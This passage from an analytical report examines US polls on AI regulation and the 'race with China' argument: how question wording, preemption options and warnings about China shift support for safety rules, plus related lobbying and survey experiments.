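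In its key findings, TechNet describes the voters who worry about faster progress abroad as an "overwhelming majority". But when asked who was leading the race, 48% of the same voters picked the United States, 25% picked China and 25% were unsure. Many of those who expressed concern must have been reacting to a possibility the pollster raised, not to something they already believed. In Pew's poll, only 12% picked the United States. Pew offered a tie as an answer and polled all adults seven months later, so the two results don't show how far opinion moved, but they do suggest that many people have no firm idea of who is ahead.

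Industry groups used similar questions before the 2024 election. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, cites a poll by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, in *Voters Want Candidates to Focus on Advancing U.S. Competitiveness*. The poll found that 90% of likely voters in battleground states were concerned that China "could gain a lasting tech advantage, costing millions of American jobs". The question combines a technological loss with an economic one. The result is also weak evidence of voters' priorities, because almost every worry that NetChoice lists from the poll, from inflation to cyberattacks, drew about 90%.

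David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, cited a survey in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI would do more good than harm. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. He blamed donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and considers an AI catastrophe one of the gravest dangers. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calculates that a small circle of these donors has spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing such risks.

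Sacks then linked this pessimism to the race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he called the pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" and said that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race". *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) traces Sacks's survey figures to 2025 research from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

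Those he accused rejected the charge. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest donor by Weiss-Blatt's account, told Roytburg that it saw enormous potential in AI as well as "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that the public worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the donors fear.

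The 83% and 39% cannot settle this dispute, because a difference between two countries doesn't show what caused it. Nor does the survey show that Americans want too much regulation, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want safety tests. Changes over time within the United States are more useful, and propaganda alone doesn't explain them well. Napolitan News found that the share of Americans who considered AI programs good for the country rose from 35% in June 2023 to 48% in July 2025, then fell to 39% by March 2026. The donors were already active while opinion was improving. AP-NORC's results partly support both sides. Protecting workers, which Adelstein would expect to matter, was about as popular as human control, but human control is the issue that the donor-funded groups have campaigned on.

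The race argument also has financial backing. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It and its affiliates have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. In the first quarter of 2026, the super PAC itself raised $25 million, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. Andreessen Horowitz was also behind the 2024 website against California's AI bill.

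Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who lead the super PAC Leading the Future, say rapid development and light regulation are crucial to the race against China and to economic security. But in a statement to Axios about the candidates they support, they described a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities". They offer voters both competitiveness and safety without asking them to choose between the two, and the race argument does worst when voters have to choose. Advocacy groups that want Democrats to refuse the super PAC's support have responded with domestic concerns, including rising costs, harm to children, lost jobs and the power of a few technology companies.

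## Why the results differ, and whether the China argument changes minds

Warnings about China seem to reduce support for AI rules, at least among people who have just read them. However, the poll with the largest drop had no comparison group, and even after the warnings, more people favored limits on AI than favored speed. Much of the remaining disagreement between polls comes from how the answer options were worded, especially on preemption.

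### Testing the argument on voters

The drop appears in America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online on May 11–14, 2024, and asked four questions:

1. Do you prefer policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, or policies that limit its development? Limits won by 66% to 19%.
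2. Slowing AI development at home could make China and its Communist Party the world leader. Which is the greater risk to Americans' safety? Chinese leadership worried 43% more, and rapid American development worried 36% more.
3. How much do you trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI? Some 74% had no trust.
4. The first question again. This time limits won by 50% to 33%.

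The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. According to the slides, 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favor of rapid development, but 14 points is only the net gain. More people may have switched if others moved the opposite way.

The poll had no control group that answered the first question twice and skipped the two about China, so it is unclear how much of the shift the warnings caused. Some people change their answer simply because a pollster asks again, which they may take as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The China questions were also one-sided, since they linked slower development to Chinese leadership and raised doubts about an international agreement but gave no reason for wanting limits. At best, the poll measures how people respond a few minutes after hearing a warning with no counterargument.

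Among baby boomers and older voters, 49% considered Chinese leadership the greater risk, and support for speed rose from 14% to 30%. Among Generation Z, only 23% considered it the greater risk, and support for speed barely changed, from 34% to 35%. If repetition alone had caused the shift, support should have risen among young voters too, so the warnings probably had some effect, although the Generation Z sample was small.

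A randomized experiment found smaller shifts in opinion. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told all respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. In one, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third repeated Musk's warning and added Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

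Respondents then rated two statements, one for investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and one for cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. The article about staying ahead did little to change either answer. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The experiment is an imperfect test of the race argument because it concerned military spending rather than safety rules. Also, even the people who read no article had just heard that a race was under way, so the argument may have already had some effect on every group.

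The Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against preemption, showed voters quotations without naming the speakers (Toscano and Stone 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks's statement that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win", partly by removing red tape, and 21% disagreed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment. The Sacks quotation doesn't mention China, so it omits what may be the most persuasive part of the race argument. The survey also measured agreement with the statement, not whether reading it changed anyone's opinion of a policy.

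In a political campaign, voters who hear the China argument usually hear a reply to it too. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey that gave 1,202 adults arguments on both sides, reviewed by experts from each side. One proposal was a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control. Majorities of 60–64% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that restraint could give America's enemies the upper hand. But 74–81% found the arguments for it convincing, and 74% favored the treaty in the end. Autonomous weapons may frighten people more than commercial AI does, but the result suggests that a version of the race argument can convince most people without producing a majority against restrictions.

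### What each answer contains

Pollsters also get different results because they offer different choices. The table compares questions from four sponsors.

| Question | Cautious answer | Faster or China-focused answer | Stated cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute 2024, in TIME | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | None, though the other answer implies not being first |
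| Gallup 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | Slower development |
| Fox News December 2025, in Balara | A careful approach to manage potential risks | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | None, though the other answer implies losing ground |
| America's New Majority Project, first question | Put limits on AI development | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | None |
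| America's New Majority Project, second question | Rapid American development is the greater risk | Chinese leadership is the greater risk | China could become the world leader |

The AI Policy Institute's cautious answer combines caution with a promise of security, and Gallup's mentions safety without specifying any rules. "Limits" is less attractive than either because it mentions no benefit. It got 66%, while the cautious answers from Gallup and Fox News got about 80%.

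Some of that gap comes from undecided respondents. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 15% said they didn't know, whereas nearly everyone in Fox's poll chose one of its two answers. Among people who chose a side in the first poll, 78% supported limits (66 ÷ (66 + 19)), close to Fox's result even though only Fox's question mentioned China. Naming China in an answer may therefore do little to reduce support for caution. After the two questions about China, the same calculation gives 60% (50 ÷ (50 + 33)). Spelling out how caution could help China seems to reduce support more, although the polls were 19 months apart.

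Results also vary widely within a single poll. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The lowest figure came from a question about national security testing that included critics' fear that it could slow American AI development. The highest came from a choice between guardrails and no regulation, which included no such criticism. The institute is right that oversight won every time, but the 19-point spread means that no single figure should be treated as the level of public support.

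Wording changes complicate comparisons over time too. In AI Policy Institute polls, the share of respondents who prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies over giving developers freedom to innovate rose from 52% in January 2025 to 71% in June 2026. But the 2026 version of that answer option also included maintaining America's strategic advantage.

### Two polls on state AI laws

Two sponsors can get very different results when they poll on preemption. In November 2025, TechNet asked voters whether they would prefer a single national policy on AI or 50 states each making their own, "even if neither is exactly right." Voters chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. The question had no "unsure" option and came right after one about other countries moving faster than the United States. When TechNet repeated it after a series of messages, most of them against separate state laws,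 the result was 75% to 25%.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute offered three arrangements and found little support for barring state rules:

- 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI.
- 50% said states should be allowed to regulate it until Congress passes federal legislation.
- 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, with no mention of Congress.
- 14% were not sure.

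The people who want states to act until Congress does can explain most of the difference. They oppose a ban on state laws today, but many would presumably choose a national policy over 50 separate ones. Adding them to the 16% gives 66%, compared with 20% for lasting state control. Excluding undecided respondents, the split is 77% to 23%, close to TechNet's result. The AI Policy Institute instead adds the same people to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority.

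Even this may overstate support for eventual preemption, because TechNet's poll didn't offer the option of national rules that states could strengthen. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll from the same week by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, included that option. It found that 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, while 34% wanted a single standard that they couldn't. Respondents had already answered several questions about a Republican plan to block state laws, which may have pushed Democrats toward the first answer. But in an earlier and simpler question, respondents also preferred letting states make AI laws, by 52% to 35%.

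The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) fits this pattern, with 52% saying the federal government should take the lead in regulating AI. A voter can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to stop states from regulating AI. TechNet has good evidence that people dislike the idea of 50 separate policies, but not that they want Congress to block state laws before writing national ones.

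### Whether voters think rules cost the lead

None of these polls asked outright whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead, so the evidence is indirect.

In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked people which of two approaches to keeping a lead over China they preferred. Even with that goal stated, only 25% chose subsidies and lighter regulation, intended to speed America up. Export controls and security requirements, intended to hold China back, got 45%, and 30% weren't sure. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers.

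Both answers combine separate policies, however. Someone might want subsidies and strict safety rules, or export controls and no other restrictions. "Security requirements" could also mean protecting AI models from theft rather than testing whether they are dangerous. The result shows that many voters prefer another way to stay ahead, but not that they think safety tests have no drawbacks.

Support for export controls, which don't change domestic safety rules, has been steady. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, 63% of voters said exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries should be illegal, according to TIME. The figure was the same in January 2025, and 64% supported broader controls on AI software and hardware in June 2026.

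People can also see drawbacks to AI rules and still want them. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 59–69% found arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the argument that too much caution "will hurt innovation". Yet 79% favored making such programs pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 + 79 − 100 = 38% of adults found an argument against the rules convincing and still supported the test. These results don't show how many people expect slower innovation to put China ahead.

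The experiment by Zhang and Dafoe also suggests that many people don't see military investment and cooperation with China as rival goals. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale where −1 would mean that people who favored one always opposed the other. Most people still didn't want both, since only 29% of those who favored cooperation also favored more military investment. People who had read Musk's warning were more likely to treat the two as alternatives, so whether voters see a trade-off may depend on whether someone has just explained it to them.

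### How firm the opinions are

Many Republicans depart from their usual view of regulation when asked about AI. Demand Progress found that 61% of Republicans worried more about the government regulating business too much than too little, but 62% worried more that it would regulate AI too little. Respondents had just answered two questions about technology companies' trustworthiness and influence, which may have increased the second figure, but the contrast is large.

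The parties agree less when poll questions involve other countries. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports a May poll that asked people to choose between safe, well-regulated AI, "even if that means China develops faster", and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. In a poll the same month, Fox News (2026) found that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act independently.

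Republicans sounded more open to an AI agreement with China when a pollster mentioned Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, asked 750 Republican voters whether they would support Trump in negotiating one, and 77% said yes. Two years earlier, 82% of Republicans in the America's New Majority Project poll had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with such agreements. People can support talks while doubting the other side, but Trump's name probably helped. If he can make an agreement with China popular among Republicans, he may also be able to make safety rules less popular by arguing that they help China.

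So far, voters don't see AI regulation as a clear dividing line between the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", a larger share than on any other issue. Shaw, a Republican pollster who helps run the Fox News poll, called attitudes toward AI regulation "fluid" in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026).

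Fewer people are undecided than before, though. In January 2025, 48% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred a temporary ban on larger AI systems, 18% preferred no regulation and 34% weren't sure. By June 2026, 63% supported a similar ban, 17% supported no regulation and 19% weren't sure. The later poll covered likely voters, who may have firmer opinions, but the undecided don't appear to have moved toward no regulation.

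It is harder to tell whether these opinions decide votes. In the Demand Progress poll, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, 30% said more likely and 25% weren't sure. Toscano and Stone improved on this kind of question by randomly varying a candidate's party and position on AI. Making companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but not elsewhere.

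The random assignment allows a fair comparison between positions, but people still had to predict their own behavior. Toscano and Stone advise taking such predictions "with a grain of salt". Their experiment also didn't include a candidate's reasons for supporting preemption. A Republican who said that state laws were helping China might lose fewer votes.

A seven-country experiment suggests that the preference for safety doesn't depend on loaded wording but may be weaker than the largest poll results imply. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would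 apply nationally or internationally.

Across the seven countries, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. But in some 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, which pulls both figures toward 50%. If *p* is the percentage who chose safety when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *p* = 56,

so *p* is about 60%. That is a clear preference, but far from Gallup's 80% to 9%. The American preference for safety was among the strongest of the seven, so the US figure is probably somewhat higher. Inattention may also have reduced it, since 43.5% of the Americans failed a demanding attention check. Americans preferred government rules to company rules but had no clear preference between national and international ones.

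The proposals didn't mention China or a race, so the experiment can't show how Americans would weigh safety against losing the lead. Across the countries, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people experience the technology's effects. Support for rules could therefore grow after a serious AI accident or weaken over a long period without one, regardless of what politicians say about China.
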